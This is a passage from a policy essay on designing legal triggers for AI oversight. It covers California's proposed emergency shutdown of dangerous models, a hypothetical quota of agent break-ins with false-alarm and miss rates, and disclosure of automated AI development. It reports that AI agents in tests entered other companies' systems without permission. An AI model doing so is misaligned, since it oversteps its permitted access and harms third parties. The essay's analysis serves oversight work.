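- when the duty ends

California's proposed shutdown power has most of these parts. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, although the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order once the danger had passed. The phrase "compelling evidence" gives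 officials the room for judgement they need in an emergency, but it could lead to months of argument if it were used in a trigger for a lasting rule.

Incident counts can make poor triggers. Abraham and colleagues, who prefer expert judgement, had data on 75 self-driving car incidents over 128 months, mostly from news reports. Of those months, 57% had no incidents, and the average reporting delay was 170 days. A monthly count that sparse would rise and fall largely by chance, and a trigger based on it would respond about half a year late.

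Mengesha and colleagues do not estimate a harm when the highest plausible figure is more than 100 times the lowest. That is good practice for researchers, but a legal trigger that did nothing when data were poor would reward developers for keeping poor records. The law could instead require developers with inadequate records to improve them by a fixed date.

The verifier must also exist before the trigger is needed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework for listing obligations that depend on unstated prerequisites. A trigger that relied on licensed auditors would have the same problem if the state had not licensed any.

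### An invented trigger for break-ins by agents

Suppose a law covers developers that test AI agents with internet access. A break-in occurs when an agent enters someone else's computer system without permission, and repeated attacks by one model on the same target count once. If a developer's agents reach five break-ins per 200,000 test runs in a quarter, a state-assigned auditor has ten days to verify the count. The developer then has 14 days to block every internet connection from its tests except those the auditor approves. This duty ends after a year unless a regulator renews it.

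Lawmakers will tolerate at most one break-in per 100,000 runs and consider four dangerous. A developer with 200,000 runs a quarter would average two break-ins at the tolerable rate and eight at the dangerous rate. If break-ins occur independently, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of a wrong result each quarter.

| Share of break-ins found | False alarm at the tolerable rate | Miss at the dangerous rate |
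|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 10% |
| Half | 0.4% | 63% |
| A quarter | 0.02% | 95% |

A dangerous developer can therefore avoid the duty by searching badly. If a developer found only half of a set of staged break-ins, the auditor could lower its threshold from five to three. The chance of a miss would fall to 24%, but the chance of a false alarm would rise to 8%. Both would be lower if the developer found every break-in.

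The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of companies. If ten developers each had incidents at the tolerable rate and every incident were detected, there would be a 42% chance each quarter that at least one developer triggered the duty. That may be acceptable when the duty is to secure a test environment for a year, but it would be far too high if the duty were to withdraw a product.

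Anthropic's search of its old tests shows how much the wording matters. It found six runs with break-ins out of 141,006. If they had all taken place in one quarter, the rate would have been 8.5 per 200,000, well above the threshold. But the law would count the four attacks on one company as one break-in, reducing the total to three and the rate to 4.3 per 200,000, so the duty would not start.

The trigger would miss some dangers even with perfect records. A single break-in could shut down a hospital, so the law would need to let one such event start the duty by itself. A developer could lower its rate by adding thousands of runs in which no agent would attack anything, unless the auditor counted different kinds of test separately. The trigger would also not cover agents that customers use. Companies may discover break-ins months later, so auditors would need to be able to reopen earlier quarters.

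### When incidents are the wrong evidence

Counting break-ins would not reveal that a model could help someone make a biological virus. A trigger for that risk would have to use test results from before the model's release. For example, safeguards could become compulsory if evaluators found that novices using the model completed many more steps of a harmless laboratory task than novices without it. The trigger would still need a verifier, a deadline and an expiry date, but it would not require anyone to have been harmed.

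California's proposals use this kind of evidence for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could limit the practice. Officials could see that figure rise before anything went wrong, but they could not determine from it at what level the danger begins.

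Detecting slow, widespread harms requires comparing people or products, as it did with the heart attacks from Vioxx. The November report covers only catastrophic risk, leaving out discrimination, job losses and harm to children's mental health. Its advisers argue that auditors trained to test for catastrophes will make it easier to assess other harms later. That may be true of a biased hiring tool, which an auditor can test with invented applicants, but harm to a child may become measurable only after months of use.
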